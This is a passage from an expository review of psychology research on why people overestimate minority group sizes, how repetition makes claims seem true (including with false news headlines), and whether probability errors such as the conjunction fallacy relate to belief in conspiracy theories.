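Eye-tracking evidence gives this idea some support. In *Oversampling of minority categories drives misperceptions of group compositions*, Khaw, Kranton and Huettel (2021) tracked where people looked when briefly shown a group of men and women. Participants looked disproportionately at whichever sex was in the minority and overestimated its share.

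In one of the experiments by Kardosh and colleagues, white American participants overestimated the minority on the screen by more when its faces were Black than when they were white. Kardosh and colleagues concluded that knowing which group is a minority in society adds to the overestimation. Gayet, Sahakian and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for social factors in the overestimation of individuals from minority groups*, objected that darker faces stood out more because the screen was white. They repeated the experiment with 199 people, using a white background for some and a black one for others, and the difference in overestimation between Black and white faces changed with the background. The same happened with another 195 people who saw dark and light grey discs instead of faces.

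This is a strong objection to the claim about social knowledge, but not to the basic finding, since Gayet and colleagues agree that people overestimate whatever is rare in a display, including marbles. Kardosh and two colleagues defended their claim in a reply published the same month, *Minority salience as a social and cognitive phenomenon*.

### The exchange of 2026

In February 2026 Kardosh and Sklar, in *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation*, a letter responding to Guay and colleagues, argued that rescaling cannot produce two of their results. The first came from experiments in which 45% of the faces were Black. According to Scientific American's *People Think Minority Groups Are Bigger Than They Really Are*, white participants guessed about 59% on average and Black participants about 56%. Rescaling moves a guess toward the prior but not past it, so if people expect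 a minority to be less than half of the total, rescaling cannot turn 45% into 59%.

Rescaling was therefore not the only thing affecting those guesses. In the 2022 survey, Black respondents also put the Black share of the population at 52%, and the average guess for gun owners was 54%, so something other than rescaling toward 50% or less must have raised those guesses too. Landy and colleagues had allowed for this, since they expected some people to have a distorted picture of particular groups.

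A rough calculation with Brower and Landy's extra term suggests that salience alone explains only part of people's errors about a whole country. If salience alone turned 45% into 59%, it multiplied the odds by about 1.75. The same multiplier would raise the estimate for a 12% group to only 19%, far below the 41% that Americans guessed for Black people. The multiplier would be larger if the participants had also rescaled their guesses. But it comes from estimates of faces that people had just seen on a screen, and nobody can view the US population that way.

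Kardosh and Sklar's second argument rests on a difference between Black and white faces, which they replicated in a preregistered study. When each group made up 25% of the faces, participants overestimated the share of Black faces by more than the share of white faces. Americans presumably expect to see more white people than Black people, so rescaling should have raised the guesses for white faces more. Kardosh and Sklar do not discuss the background colour in their letter, so they do not answer Gayet and colleagues' point that contrast alone can produce such a difference. Their evidence from guesses above 50% is therefore stronger.

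Kardosh and Sklar accept that both processes probably contribute. Guay and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply.

Further surveys could separate the accounts by comparing groups of the same size. Rescaling predicts similar guesses for all of them, while salience predicts higher guesses for groups that are easy to notice. The closest comparison in the 2022 survey is between left-handed people and Black people, who make up about the same share of adults. Respondents guessed 34% for left-handed people and 41% for Black people, so most of the error is common to both. The seven-point difference could come from salience, news coverage or fear, and one pair of groups is not enough to identify the cause.

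Researchers could also vary how much people know. Rescaling should weaken as people become more certain, whereas a bias in what people notice could persist however many faces they see. Eminente and colleagues found that people overestimated the share of people of colour less often for their own neighbourhood than for the country. Rescaling would explain this if people are surer about their neighbourhood, but so would news coverage that inflates only their national estimates. To support the fear account, researchers would need to find that threatened people guess higher for a group they fear than for a neutral group of the same size, even when they are equally sure of both.

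### Effects on political attitudes

People who worry about these errors usually assume that they affect politics, for instance by making immigration seem more threatening. In 2025 YouGov tested this assumption by asking 3,906 Americans to estimate the shares of transgender people, gun owners, college graduates, pet owners and car owners. Half first read reference points, such as that 3% of adults is about the population of Washington State. Half, chosen independently of the first group, learned the true figures after guessing. Everyone then gave their views on gun control and on which public bathrooms transgender people should be allowed to use.

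The reference points lowered the guesses for small and large groups alike. Guesses about transgender people and gun owners became more accurate, but guesses about pet and car owners became less accurate, and the average error rose. The reference points and the true figures each had at most a very small effect on people's policy views. Among respondents who saw neither, those who thought transgender people made up at least 5% of adults were slightly less likely to support bathroom restrictions, the opposite of what YouGov had expected.

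The political scientists Sides and Citrin had similarly found that telling Americans the correct number of immigrants improved their knowledge somewhat but did not make them more supportive of immigration. Rescaling could explain this, since people whose picture of the country was already roughly right would learn little from the correction.

Kardosh and Sklar cite one of their own experiments as evidence that accurate figures do matter. Participants who learned the true share of a minority were more supportive of policies to promote diversity than those who relied on their own impressions. Both results may be right. The participants in that experiment were judging whether a minority was already well represented, which depends directly on its share. Views on guns and bathrooms depend much less on how many people own guns or are transgender.

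## Attribute substitution and belief in repeated claims, 2002–2026

For almost thirty years, the heuristics and biases programme had no general definition of a heuristic. In his Nobel lecture of December 2002, Kahneman recalled that he and Tversky had variously described heuristics as principles, processes and sources of cues. He thought this had done no harm, because there were only three heuristics and each was adequately defined. Gigerenzer, by contrast, had complained for years that the heuristics could explain almost any result. Kahneman and the psychologist Shane Frederick supplied a single definition in *Representativeness Revisited* (2002). Their definition also offers a reason why people more readily believe claims they have heard before.

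### One definition for every heuristic

Kahneman and Frederick proposed that a heuristic is an attribute substitution, in which a person answers a hard question by unknowingly answering an easier, related one. Suppose someone asks what proportion of long-distance relationships break up within a year. Few people know, but most can tell at once whether examples of quick break-ups come to mind. They then give a proportion based on how easily they thought of examples.

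Representativeness and availability fit this definition, with resemblance replacing probability and ease of recall replacing frequency. Anchoring does not fit, because a person who considers 1,200 miles before estimating the length of the Mississippi is still thinking about its length, and the anchor only makes one particular length come to mind more easily. Kahneman therefore dropped anchoring from the list of heuristics but still used it to explain how people correct their first impressions. He argued that a first impression acts as an anchor, so the correction is usually too small. This argument depends on the idea that people adjust too little, which later experiments have not supported well.

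The new definition also covers judgments that don't involve probability. In one study that Kahneman describes, households said how much they would pay to stop migratory birds from drowning. The average was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. Kahneman argues that people value a typical case, such as one drowning bird, and ignore the number of birds. In another study, patients rated the overall unpleasantness of a colonoscopy. Their ratings had almost no correlation (0.03) with its length, which ranged from 4 to 66 minutes, but a correlation of 0.67 with the average of their pain at its worst and at the end.

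Kahneman thought the most important addition to the original heuristics was the affect heuristic, which Paul Slovic and his colleagues had proposed. People who rely on it judge a technology's risks and benefits by whether they like the technology. Kahneman regretted that he and others had been slow to recognize this heuristic. In the early 1970s, social psychologists took emotional bias for granted, and the idea of purely intellectual errors was new.

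### Fast thinking and weak checking

Kahneman attributed substitution to fast, automatic thinking, which psychologists had begun to call System 1. Slow, effortful thinking, or System 2, can catch the error but often doesn't. His paper *A Perspective on Judgment and Choice* (2003) illustrates this with a puzzle of Frederick's. Someone pays $1.10 in total for a bat and a ball, and the bat is a dollar dearer than the ball. The puzzle asks for the price of the ball. Nearly all people think first of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The ball costs 5 cents. Although the answer takes only seconds to check, 47 of 93 Princeton students and 164 of 293 University of Michigan students got it wrong.

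In their 1974 comparison of heuristics with judging distance by sharpness, Tversky and Kahneman wrote as if people would inevitably misjudge distances in haze. Kahneman revised this in 2002, pointing out that people know when the day is hazy and could allow for it. A mountain looks too far away because the visual system does not correct for haze, and people misjudge its distance because they also fail to use what they know. The graduate students who judged Tom W. likewise knew that some fields were much larger than others.

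The two-system account therefore predicts that people will err more when they are hurried or distracted, and less when something reminds them of the relevant rule. Kahneman cites studies in support of both predictions. For example, the psychologists Richard Nisbett, David Krantz and their colleagues gave people problems with the same statistical structure but on different topics. People used statistical reasoning most often about games of chance, sometimes about sport, and rarely about an individual's psychology. Other researchers could not reproduce several of the priming studies that Kahneman later used to illustrate fast thinking, but the bat-and-ball errors and the Tom W. rankings do not depend on those studies.

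### Does substitution explain too much?

Kahneman wrote that there is no finite list of heuristic attributes. This strengthens Gigerenzer's complaint, because a researcher who sees an error can nearly always think of an easier question that people might have answered instead.

Kahneman replies, as he and Tversky did in 1996, that researchers can measure the supposed substitute separately and see whether the two sets of answers match. They matched almost perfectly for Tom W., although people who used base rates properly would have ranked the fields in roughly the opposite order. In Tversky and Derek Koehler's study of 20 basketball games, people's ratings of the teams' relative strength correlated at 0.99 with other judgments of the home team's chance of winning.

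Alternatively, people may have understood the question differently. Kahneman accepts this for basketball, where people can reasonably take a question about the likely winner to mean which team is stronger. He thinks it very unlikely for Tom W., because educated people do not believe that probability and similarity are the same thing. When they notice the difference, they change their answer or abandon it.

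The matching test could have counted against the theory, since the two rankings for Tom W. might have disagreed. But a correlation between group averages does not show what any one person did, and a third factor could produce both sets of answers. It is more convincing to change the easier attribute and see whether answers to the hard question change too. Kahneman cites a survey that asked students how happy they were with their lives and how many dates they had had in the last month. The answers were almost unrelated when the happiness question came first, but their correlation was 0.66 when the dating question came first. Thinking about dating apparently left a feeling that students then reported as their happiness. But they may instead have taken the question about dates as a hint about what the researchers meant by happiness.

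Gigerenzer had also argued that a cognitive illusion is not worth much if experimenters can make it disappear. Kahneman answered that errors disappear when people think of the right rule in time. He denied that this was circular, because psychologists know from other research what helps people think of a rule. This defense works for time pressure and statistical training, which a researcher can vary in advance. It works less well when the only sign that people thought of the rule is that they answered correctly.

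### Why repeated claims seem true

It is often hard to judge whether a claim is true, but people readily sense how easy it is to read. Psychologists call this sense of ease fluency, and Kahneman counts it among the impressions that people form automatically. If people use fluency to judge truth, anything that makes a claim easier to process should also make it more believable. The simplest way to make a claim easier to process is to repeat it.

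The illusory truth effect is the rise in a statement's perceived truth after earlier exposure to it. Psychologists found it long before the theory of attribute substitution. In *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) asked college students to rate how sure they were that each of 60 statements was true or false. The statements were plausible claims about topics such as politics, sports and the arts, and few students would have known whether they were true. The students did this in three sessions, two weeks apart, and some statements appeared in every session. Belief in the repeated statements rose, whether they were true or false, while belief in the others did not.

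A 2010 meta-analysis estimated that repeating a statement raised ratings of its truth by between 0.39 and 0.53 standard deviations, depending on whether studies compared repeated statements with earlier ratings of the same statements or with new statements. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*. They found signs that small studies without significant results were missing, and an earlier review had found that 96% of studies reported significant results. After correcting for the missing studies with a curve-fitting method like the one Weingarten and Hutchinson used, they estimated the effect at 0.37 standard deviations. The original papers often left out statistics needed for the analysis, and the estimate ranged from 0.35 to 0.44 depending on how the researchers filled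 them in.

| Condition | Average effect (g) | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia and similar statements | 0.41 | 309 |
| News headlines | 0.17 | 43 |
| People only read or heard the claims at first | 0.47 | 73 |
| People first judged whether the claims were true | 0.10 | 78 |
| No sign of whether the claims were true | 0.43 | 287 |
| Signs that the claims were true | 0.70 | 33 |
| Signs that the claims were false | −0.18 | 40 |

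These averages do not adjust for other differences between the studies, but Ye and colleagues' fuller analysis agrees with most of the contrasts. Researchers do not seem to have run one large test across many laboratories. *Introducing the Truth Effect Database (TED)* (2026) describes the nearest equivalent, a database that combines more than 800,000 judgments from 59 studies with 12,249 participants.

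The effect of repetition on belief lasts for weeks but probably fades. In *The trajectory of truth*, Henderson, Simons and Barr tested people immediately and after a day, a week and a month. Repeated statements got higher truth ratings at every interval (4.52 against 4.14 on average), but the gap narrowed with time. Ye and colleagues found no consistent trend across studies as the delay grew, perhaps because studies with different delays also differed in other ways.

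Fluency is the leading explanation, and there is direct evidence that repetition makes claims easier to process. *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect* reports that people read repeated questions faster and that repetition made them readier to answer "true", even when the analysis excluded reading time. In other experiments, people who had learned to associate ease with falsehood judged repeated claims as less true, which suggests that they were using the feeling of ease and could reinterpret it.

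According to a rival account, the referential theory, people judge a claim by how many related ideas they have in memory and how well these fit together. Repetition strengthens the links between the ideas, so the claim seems more coherent. Both accounts can explain why a paraphrase raises belief about as much as an exact repetition. The referential theory deals more naturally with claims marked as false, because people could store a link that counts against the claim. On the fluency account, they have to remember the warning and use it to overrule the feeling of ease.

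The two-system account has difficulty explaining this effect. If the effect came from a quick impression that people could correct by thinking, it should be smaller in people with more cognitive ability and in people paid for accuracy. According to Ye and colleagues, neither makes much difference. Some people are nevertheless consistently more affected by repetition than others, as De Keersmaecker, Wiernik and colleagues (2025) found in *Truth by repetition reliably differs between people over time*, using 108,600 judgments from 543 people over five sessions. This difference is apparently not between intuitive and reflective thinkers.

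### Claims that people know are false

Fazio and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, found that repetition made claims seem truer even when a test afterwards showed that participants had the relevant knowledge. Researchers had long assumed that repetition had this effect only when people did not know the answer.

"Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth" (Fazio et al., 2015) compared two models of how people use knowledge and fluency, the ease of processing a claim, to judge whether the claim is true. In the first, people search their memory and rely on fluency only if they find nothing relevant. In the second, people call a claim true if it feels easy to process and search their memory only if it doesn't. The second model fitted participants' answers better, which suggests that people sometimes ignore what they know.

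*Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) challenges this comparison. The original knowledge-first model had more unknown quantities than the data could determine. It also assumed that people find the fact that refutes a falsehood as easily as the fact that confirms a truth. Once the researchers corrected both problems, the two models fitted seven older data sets about equally well.

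They then ran an experiment that could distinguish between the models. They asked 198 people to rate how interesting 60 statements were, and then to judge 120 statements, including those 60, as true or false. The fluency-first model predicts that repetition increases belief in an obvious falsehood about as much as in any other claim. Instead, repetition increased belief by 0.37 standard deviations for true statements, 0.25 for plausible false ones and 0.17 for implausible false ones. Only the knowledge-first model fitted these results.

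In a second experiment, 126 students read a hint before each statement. For example, before judging whether a glider or a helicopter is an aircraft without an engine, some read that helicopters need fuel and gliders do not. The helpful hints made students much better at telling true from false, but they did not reduce the effect of repetition. The knowledge-first model again fitted the data better than its rival, though not well. Knowledge seems to limit how much people believe a repeated falsehood without removing the effect of repetition.

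Repetition has little measurable effect on belief in absurd claims. Pennycook, Cannon and Rand (2018) asked 409 people to rate statements such as "The earth is a perfect square" on a six-point scale of truth. These averaged 1.13 when repeated and 1.11 when new, a difference that chance could easily produce. Unfamiliar false trivia, by contrast, rose from 3.39 when new to 3.77 when repeated. Fazio, Rand and Pennycook (2019) found that repetition increases belief at every level of plausibility, and argued that the scale hides the effect at the extremes. Someone who is nearly certain that the earth is not square will still choose 1 after becoming slightly less certain. The small effect on implausible statements in the 2025 experiment supports this, so repetition probably does increase belief in absurd claims, but only slightly.

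### False headlines

For a 2018 paper mainly about false news, Pennycook and colleagues showed 949 Americans twelve headlines in early 2017, six true and six false, laid out like Facebook posts, and asked whether they would share each one. After about a minute of other questions, participants rated the accuracy of 24 headlines, including the original twelve, from 1 (not at all accurate) to 4 (very accurate). Seeing a false headline once before raised its average rating from 1.65 to 1.77. The number of people who rated the false headlines as accurate on average rose from 38 to 73, only 8% of participants.

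The effect remained when Pennycook and colleagues looked only at headlines that participants did not remember seeing (1.90 against 1.83, true and false headlines combined). This fits an unnoticed substitution, since people cannot discount a headline's familiarity if they do not notice it. In a further experiment, 566 people came back after a week. False headlines averaged 1.60 if new, 1.66 if seen once and 1.70 if seen twice.

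Half the headlines in the first of these experiments favoured Democrats and half favoured Republicans, so the effect of repetition can also be compared with that of political fit. The table gives differences in the average accuracy rating.

| Comparison | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Seen before, against new | +0.12 | +0.10 |
| Fits the reader's politics, against conflicts with them | +0.19 | +0.46 |
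| False headlines carried a warning earlier, against no warning | −0.10 | 0.00 |

Political fit mattered about one and a half times as much as a single earlier exposure for false headlines, and more than four times as much for true ones. Whether the headline was true mattered far more than either, making a difference of 0.96. Repetition raised belief both in headlines that agreed with people's politics and in those that conflicted with them. In the follow-up a week later, each extra exposure added about 0.05 to the rating of a false headline. If later exposures add as much as the first two, four would match the effect of political fit on false headlines.

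Repetition probably increases belief in headlines less than belief in trivia for two reasons. Most people can already tell that many false headlines are doubtful, and the task at first exposure may make them think about accuracy. *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure* notes that Pennycook and colleagues, who asked participants about sharing the headlines, found a smaller effect than researchers who asked how funny the headlines were. Deciding whether to share a headline may lead people to consider whether it is true.

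The effect also appears across separate sittings. Lyons (2023) analysed three nationally representative American surveys in which people rated real political headlines twice, about two weeks apart. Earlier exposure raised perceived accuracy most among people over 60, particularly for false headlines, though the differences between age groups were small.

It is less clear whether repetition changes what people do. In *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions*, people who saw false anti-vaccine headlines several times rated them as more accurate than people who saw them once (2.56 against 2.18), but were no less willing to be vaccinated. Sharing a headline takes much less conviction than refusing a vaccine, and Udry and Barber (2024), in *The illusory truth effect*, conclude from a review that repetition does make people more willing to share headlines.

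### Warnings, sources and mostly true surroundings

In the warning condition, every false headline first appeared with the label "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers", which Facebook was using at the time. People later rated even these labelled headlines as more accurate than false headlines they had never seen. In the follow-up experiment, repetition outweighed the warning for headlines that were new to participants when the experiment began, but not across all the headlines. According to an earlier study that Ye and colleagues cite, plainer labels, such as "false", removed the effect of repetition. But when Ye and colleagues pooled the only five results they had on labels that cast doubt on a claim, the labels had no reliable effect.

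Information about the source may do more to reduce the effect of repetition. In a 1992 experiment by Ian Begg and colleagues, people heard statements from men and women and were told that all the speakers of one sex were lying. They still rated the liars' statements as truer than new ones. Across 16 results of this kind, however, Ye and colleagues found that marking a source as unreliable greatly weakened the effect. The difference may depend on whether people remember who said what, since those who do can give the source more weight than familiarity. A reader scrolling through headlines may not remember. *Repeating Statements Increases Source Credibility* (2025) examines whether repetition also makes people trust the speaker more.

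Believing repeated claims more may not be an error. If most of what people hear is true, a familiar claim is more likely to be true than a new one. Orchinik, Rand and Bhui (2024) develop this argument in *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect*. In their formal model, believing repeated claims more makes a person's beliefs more accurate when the source usually tells the truth, and less accurate when it usually doesn't. They tested it on 4,947 people, some of whom saw mostly true statements and others mostly false ones. The effect of repetition was much smaller among those who saw mostly false statements. Most of them showed no effect, and some believed repeated claims less.

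Ye and colleagues compared different studies and found that the share of true statements made no difference to the effect of repetition. The experiment is the better test because it changed that share and little else, while participants in most studies could not learn how many of the statements were true. This evidence suggests that people treat familiarity as a sign of truth because it usually is one, and that they can stop when it clearly isn't. Tversky and Kahneman had described heuristics in general the same way. Relying on familiarity does the most harm when people cannot tell that a source is unreliable.

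### Inattention or political identity

Repetition explains only part of belief in false news, and researchers disagree about the rest. Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, who worked on the headline experiments, think people mostly fall for false headlines because they do not stop to think. Others think people look for reasons to believe whatever favours their side, in order to protect their political identity.

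The accounts differ most clearly in their predictions about careful thinkers. If the problem is inattention, reflective people should reject false headlines from both sides, but if people use their reasoning to defend their group, the best reasoners on opposing sides should disagree most.

Pennycook and Rand measured reflection with the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles such as the bat-and-ball problem. According to *Determinants of individuals' belief in fake news*, people who did better on the test were also better at telling true headlines from false ones, whether or not the headlines fitted their politics. In later work with other colleagues, they asked some people whether headlines were accurate and others whether they would share them. Whether a headline was true had a large effect on judgments of accuracy but little effect on willingness to share. This suggests that people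 can often recognize a false headline but are not thinking about accuracy when they decide to share it. That explanation fits the finding that repetition has little effect on people who begin by judging accuracy.

The best-known evidence for identity-protective reasoning comes from Dan Kahan and colleagues, who in 2013 gave 1,111 Americans a small table of invented results. Some saw results on whether a skin cream improved patients' rashes, and others on whether crime fell in cities that had banned carrying concealed handguns. Both versions used the same numbers, and the obvious way of reading them gave the wrong answer. More numerate people did better on the skin cream version. On the handgun version they did better mainly when the right answer suited their politics, so the two political sides were furthest apart among the most numerate.

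That pattern has not held up well. In 2023, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large probability sample of Americans. However, a 2024 meta-analysis by Sultan and colleagues, covering 256,337 judgments of headlines by 11,561 Americans in 31 experiments, partly supports both sides. More analytical people were better at telling true headlines from false ones, as the inattention account predicts, but they were also more biased toward believing headlines that agreed with their politics. Showing the source beside a headline was associated with better judgments.

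Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, pooled experiments with 194,438 people from 40 countries. People rated true news as much more accurate than false news, by 1.12 standard deviations. They told the two apart equally well whether or not the news fitted their politics, but they were more sceptical of news that conflicted with their politics, true or false. These results favour the inattention account on discernment and the identity account on overall trust. The added scepticism doesn't show that people were defending their group, because someone who honestly expects bad news about one party will find such headlines more plausible.

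Paying people for accuracy helps to separate motives from honest expectations. In four experiments with 3,364 people, Rathje and colleagues (2023) offered Americans money for judging political headlines correctly. The payments reduced the partisan gap by about 30%, mostly because people became more willing to believe true headlines that favoured the other side. Paying people to pick out headlines their political allies would like made them less accurate. Loyalty can therefore distort judgment, though paying for accuracy may also have worked by making people more attentive. Most of the gap remained and probably reflects prior beliefs.

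Pfänder and Altay also found that people in these experiments were better at recognizing false news as false than true news as true, by 0.32 standard deviations.

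## Conspiracy beliefs and errors in probability, 2007–2026

A conspiracy theory joins several claims into a story, so psychologists have suspected that the conjunction fallacy, the error in the Linda problem, helps people to believe such theories. *Belief in Conspiracy Theories and Susceptibility to the Conjunction Fallacy* (Brotherton and French, 2014) gives an example from the assassination of President Kennedy. A film shows a man opening an umbrella moments before the shots, and one theory holds that he was signalling to the killers. The theory links two events that otherwise look unrelated, and together they resemble a typical plot. Someone who judges by representativeness may therefore find the whole story more probable than its parts, although adding a claim to a story cannot make it more probable.

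### Big events and big causes

People may also believe conspiracy theories because they expect a cause to resemble its effect. A momentous event then seems to need a momentous cause, and a secret plot matches the death of a president better than one disturbed man does. Psychologists call this the proportionality bias. In 2007 Patrick Leman and Marco Cinnirella tested it with versions of a newspaper story about an attempt to kill a fictional president. People who read that the president died were more likely to blame a conspiracy than those who read that the president survived, although the rest of the story was equivalent.

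Their answers may still have been reasonable. If organised plotters kill their target in 60% of attempts and lone attackers in 30%, then by Bayes' rule a death doubles the odds of a plot, and a survival cuts them to a little over half. The psychologists McCauley and Jacques analysed beliefs about presidential assassinations in this way in 1979. A difference in answers between the two versions is clear evidence of bias only if readers know that luck alone decided whether the president lived.

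### Conjunction errors among believers

Brotherton and French tested whether people who make more conjunction errors also believe more conspiracy theories. In their first study, 91 members of the public in London rated popular theories, such as the claim that Americans faked the moon landings. They rated each theory on six seven-point scales, including how plausible and coherent they found it.

The same people read 24 short scenarios. For each, they estimated the chances in 100 of two events and of both happening together. They made an error if they rated both together as more likely than at least one of the events. Eight scenarios were neutral. In one, students visit a pub near their university, and the two events are that it is a warm summer's day and that people are sitting in the beer garden. Eight hinted at the paranormal, as when a woman dreams of a house on fire and a fire breaks out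 at her sister's house. The other eight hinted at a conspiracy. In one, Patrick tests drugs for a pharmaceutical company and discovers that one raises the risk of heart disease. The two events are that a computer failure destroys his data and that the company takes him off the project.

The second study used the neutral and conspiracy scenarios with 95 first-year psychology students. Brotherton and French also changed the measure of belief, because 79% of the Londoners had disagreed that Princess Diana's death was an accident, and some of them probably blamed the photographers or the driver rather than a conspiracy. The new scale measured belief in general claims, for example that governments commit terrorist acts on their own soil and disguise their involvement.

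| Scenarios | Average errors out of 8, Londoners | Average errors out of 8, students | Correlation with conspiracy belief, Londoners | Correlation with conspiracy belief, students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 3.12 | 3.99 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Paranormal | 2.04 | – | 0.24 | – |
| Conspiracy | 3.01 | 3.75 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| All together | 8.17 (out of 24) | 7.73 (out of 16) | 0.37 | 0.29 |

Believers in conspiracy theories made more errors even in scenarios unrelated to conspiracies, such as one about beer gardens, so Brotherton and French concluded that they are more prone to the conjunction fallacy whatever the topic. The link is modest. The correlation was 0.29, which means that errors and beliefs share about 8% of their variation, and with 95 people the true correlation could plausibly be from about 0.1 to 0.45. The samples were also too small to show that the link is equally strong for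 every kind of scenario.

In *Statistical Bias and Endorsement of Conspiracy Theories* (2017), Dagnall, Denovan and colleagues found a weaker link among 246 people, most of them undergraduates. Correlations between conspiracy belief and correct answers to conjunction problems ranged from −0.15 to −0.26, and the problem's setting made no significant difference.

Dagnall and colleagues also asked which of several sequences of six coin tosses, such as HHHTTT and HTHHTT, is the most likely, when all are equally likely. Errors on these questions did not correlate significantly with conspiracy belief, though they did correlate with belief in the paranormal. This is a problem for the representativeness account, because Kahneman and Tversky had used the same shortcut to explain why irregular sequences seem more likely, so people who rely on it heavily should do badly on both kinds of question. But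 the test had only five questions about randomness, and two of them fitted poorly with the rest, so it could have missed a weak correlation.

Research on paranormal belief is also inconsistent. According to *Paranormal beliefs and cognitive function*, a systematic review, some studies found a link between paranormal belief and conjunction errors and others did not. The studies that found no link had analysed errors on other probability problems at the same time.

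### Weak reasoning or prior belief

Wabnegger, Gremsl and Schienle (2021), in *The association between the belief in coronavirus conspiracy theories, miracles*, found a different result in a study of 500 people, mostly university students in Austria. They wrote 18 scenarios, each about a coronavirus conspiracy, a miraculous healing or an everyday matter. People with stronger conspiracy beliefs made more errors only in the conspiracy scenarios, and more religious people made more errors only in the healing scenarios.

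One of the coronavirus items, which Ellwood (2021) quotes in *Conspiracy theorists and religious people are more likely to commit a conjunction*, paired the statement that the Bill Gates Foundation strives for a high vaccination rate with a longer one adding that it "thus wants to increase its wealth". The probability of the longer statement is the probability of the first claim multiplied by the probability of the second given the first. Suppose two people put the first claim at 90%. A person convinced of the motive might put it at 95% given the first claim, which makes the joint probability about 86%. A sceptic might put the motive at 5%, which makes the joint probability 4.5%. If each person's estimates are off by five points, the believer can easily rate the longer statement as more probable, while the sceptic cannot. The believer will therefore make more errors even if the two reason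 equally well.

This calculation cannot explain the errors about beer gardens, so neutral questions are the best way to tell weak reasoning from prior belief. The Austrian study's neutral questions are not a strong test, because its participants made few errors and held few conspiracy beliefs. About a fifth were psychology students with a solid background in statistics. Brotherton and French's results are therefore better evidence on neutral questions, despite their smaller samples.

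Newer research uses a related rule, that the probabilities of two claims that cannot both be true must not add up to more than 100%. In 2012 Wood, Douglas and Sutton reported that people who believed more strongly that MI6, the British secret service, had murdered Princess Diana also believed more strongly that she had faked her own death. Van Prooijen and colleagues replied in 2023 that the correlation came mostly from people who rejected both theories. On average, fewer than 3% of their participants endorsed two incompatible theories.

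Miani, Cruz and Lewandowsky (2026), in *Still very much dead and alive*, reanalysed eight such studies with 8,590 participants. They converted each rating to a probability between 0 and 1 and measured how far each pair of ratings went over the limit:

incoherence = (a + b − 1) / √2 if a + b is more than 1, and otherwise 0

A person who assigns a probability of 0.9 to the murder and 0.4 to the faked death exceeds the maximum total of 1 by 0.3, which gives a score of 0.3/√2, or about 0.21. Among participants with high conspiracy belief, 58% exceeded the maximum on at least one pair of claims, compared with 11% of the others.

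The gap between 3% and 58% comes partly from the counting method. On a five-point scale, "agree" becomes 0.75 and "unsure" becomes 0.5, so a person who agrees with one theory and is unsure about the other already counts as incoherent, because the two values add up to more than 1. The measure also favours sceptics, since the total for someone who rejects both theories can never exceed 1.

Miani and colleagues designed an experiment to avoid these problems. They asked 469 Americans for explicit probabilities about invented events in Europe. In one, an eight-year-old skier goes missing for three days while her father, a politician, asks for public money to search for her. Some pairs of explanations involved conspiracies, such as her father hiding her to misuse the money or her escaping from secret forced labour. Others involved accidents, such as a fall from a cliff or an avalanche. In another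 set of pairs, one statement denied the other, so the two probabilities had to add up to 100%.

People with stronger conspiracy beliefs were more likely to break the rule in pairs of accidents and in pairs where one statement denied the other, which points to a general weakness in checking answers for consistency. With conspiracy explanations, they were also more likely to break the rule and broke it by more, which Miani and colleagues attribute to the believers' worldview. Some of the pairs may not be strictly incompatible, since an avalanche could sweep a child off a cliff. But that objection does not apply to a statement and its denial, so the evidence for a general weakness is fairly good. Prior belief seems to add to this weakness when the topic is a conspiracy.

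### Whether the errors cause the beliefs

All these studies compare people who already differ in their beliefs, and at least three explanations fit the results. People who misjudge probabilities may come to accept conspiracy theories. People who accept the theories may instead learn to see hidden links everywhere, including in other questions. Or something else, such as little interest in careful thinking, may produce both. Dagnall and colleagues found that a statistical model in which errors lead to beliefs fitted slightly better than the reverse, but they measured everything in one sitting, so their data cannot show the direction of causation.

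There is some experimental evidence that beliefs affect reasoning. In one experiment in *Connecting the dots*, participants in a pro-conspiracy condition saw more patterns in world events than those in an anti-conspiracy condition (averages of 4.73 and 4.36, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation). The pro-conspiracy group also believed slightly more in existing conspiracy theories.

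Researchers could test whether relying on resemblance causes conspiracy belief by teaching the conjunction rule to a random half of the participants, or by showing people a theory beside a shorter version of it, and then measuring belief some weeks later. They could also write several versions of an account that differ only in how closely they resemble a typical plot. Wabnegger and colleagues suggest testing whether information about conjunction errors lowers conspiracy belief.

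The closest experiments so far tried to change people's general style of thinking. In 2014 Swami and colleagues reported that prompting people to think analytically lowered their belief in conspiracy theories. Većkalov, Gligorić and Petrović repeated two of the experiments with large samples in 2024 and found no evidence of the effect. A brief prompt may be too weak to change how people think, so teaching could still have an effect.

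### Plausible conspiracy theories

Imhoff and Bertlich (2024), in *Are conspiracy beliefs a sign of flawed cognition?*, object that researchers have mostly studied theories that are probably false, although some suspected conspiracies are real. In the 1960s, for example, American activists suspected that the government was infiltrating their movements, and stolen FBI files later proved them right. Brotherton and French, however, define a conspiracy theory as "unverified and relatively implausible". If the theories in a questionnaire are all implausible, a correlation with poor reasoning may show only that poor reasoners agree with false statements, whether or not these involve a conspiracy.

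Imhoff's group tested this with invented theories, three that people had judged plausible and three implausible. People who scored lower on the Cognitive Reflection Test were more likely to believe the implausible theories. So were people who agreed more readily with impressive-sounding nonsense. None of the measures of thinking predicted belief in the plausible theories.

In a second experiment, participants considered several explanations of an event, including a conspiracy, and then received three rounds of further evidence. This evidence supported the conspiracy for some participants and a different explanation for others. Agreement with the conspiracy was associated with a less rational thinking style only when the evidence supported a different explanation. The conspiracy explanation was the same for both groups, so its conspiratorial content cannot have caused the difference.

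Imhoff and Bertlich concede that vaguer questions do not fully solve the problem. Answers to statements such as "there are secret organizations that have great influence on political decisions" still correlated with the measures of thinking, though more weakly. They suspect that the correlation would shrink or reverse in very corrupt countries, where such statements are often true.

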